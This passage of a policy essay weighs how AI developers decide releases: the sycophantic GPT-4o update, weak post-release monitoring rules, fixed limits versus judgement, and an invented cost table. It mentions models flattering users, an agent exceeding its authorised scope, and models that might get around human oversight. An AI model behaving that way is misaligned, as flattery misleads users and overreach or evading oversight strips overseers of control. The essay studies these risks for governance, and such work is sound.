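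A safety case for the GPT-4o update in April 2025 could have reported good results on every test in the release process and still omitted sycophancy, because no test for it existed. A section for dissent would have given the testers' doubts a formal place in the document, but someone would still have had to decide how much weight they deserved.

### What outside rules require

A law could take part of that decision away from developers by requiring them to monitor their models or to stay below a certain failure rate. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026), a lawyer's summary of recent developments, reports that methods for monitoring after release lag behind the rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in its report AI 800-4 that research on monitoring exists, but that there are no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for AI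 systems in use.

Several of its reasons came up in earlier sections on monitors. Operators rarely have enough correctly labelled cases from real use to check how many failures a monitor misses. There is no standard way to detect a change in performance in a system that can produce different outputs from the same input. Companies disagree about what counts as an incident, which makes their reports hard to compare. User feedback is often biased or too scarce to be useful, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

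Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to monitor how these systems perform in use, analyse the data they collect, and use the results to manage risks. High-risk systems include those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard, also requires documented monitoring.

Gauci describes these as duties to monitor and respond, and mentions no maximum rate of false alarms or missed detections. Regulators would have trouble enforcing such a number while the metrics remain unsettled. If a law allowed false alarms in 1% of cases, one company might count responses and another conversations. Both could claim to comply, although a 1% rate per response can mean a far higher rate per conversation. A limit on missed detections would be even harder to check, because it requires counting failures that nobody noticed.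 Gauci suggests that technical standards under Article 40 of the Act, along with clearer guidance, could help close the gap.

The most advanced models also come under other rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers catastrophic and systemic risks, and OpenAI says it applies to its released models and, in some cases, to internal ones that might get around human oversight. That scope could include an agent that ignores its limits, but a chatbot that flatters its users would be much harder to fit into it, although the GPT-4o update reached far more people than most agent failures do.

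### Fixed limits and judgement

Developers have little outside guidance on which numerical limits to use, so they have to decide how strictly to bind themselves. They can set limits before testing and refuse to release any model that exceeds them, or they can let experienced people weigh all the evidence after testing.

The GPT-4o decision is a good argument for fixed limits. OpenAI's staff had an update that users seemed to like, and doubts that they could not quantify. People in that position can easily find reasons to dismiss a warning. A fixed limit is harder to dismiss because it is chosen before anyone knows which model it will block. It also prevents standards from slipping gradually from one release to the next, and if the developer publishes it, outsiders can check whether the company kept to it.

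But a fixed limit works only for failures that the developer measures. The GPT-4o update did well on the existing tests, so no limit on them would have stopped it. A limit also treats a measured rate as more certain than it is. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and one by a factor of 21, so a model can be on the wrong side of a limit without anyone knowing. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of limits, as it does with repeated checks, so even a good model may fail at least one test by bad luck.

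Developers can also meet a limit in ways that make the model worse. An agent that asks permission before every step would never exceed its authorised scope, but hardly anyone would want to use it. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing tasks and worse at staying in scope, and a limit on either one alone would not have shown the trade-off. Someone has to judge how much risk to accept in exchange for persistence, even if that judgement is later expressed as a number.

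A developer can combine the two approaches, but the results depend on how it does so. In this invented example, the testers described earlier object to 60% of bad updates and 15% of good ones, a set of measured limits blocks 50% of bad updates and 10% of good ones, and the two make unrelated mistakes. The developer could delay an update only when both give a warning, or whenever either does. The table shows the results for 100 updates, five of them bad, counting the harm of delaying one good update as 1.

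| Rule | Bad updates stopped | Good updates delayed | Total cost if a bad release costs 9 | Total cost if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay if both warn | 1.5 | 1.4 | 33 | 176 |
| Delay if either warns | 4 | 22.3 | 31 | 72 |

For a moderately harmful fault, the two rules lead to almost the same losses, and a developer might reasonably prefer the one with fewer delays. For a severe fault, letting either warning stop the release leads to less than half the losses. In April 2025 OpenAI in effect required both warnings to stop a release, because it gave good measurements more weight than the testers' doubts. It has since promised to block launches on impressions alone. If it keeps that promise, either warning will be enough to stop a release, and many more good updates will be delayed.

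Any such rule also depends on who can set it aside. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development or release. The companies also reserved the right to revise those policies as they learned more about the risks. Revising a policy is sensible when a test turns out to be faulty, but the right to do so also lets a company relax a limit just as a model is about to exceed it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Their review is most useful if they can reject changes to a limit after seeing the test results.
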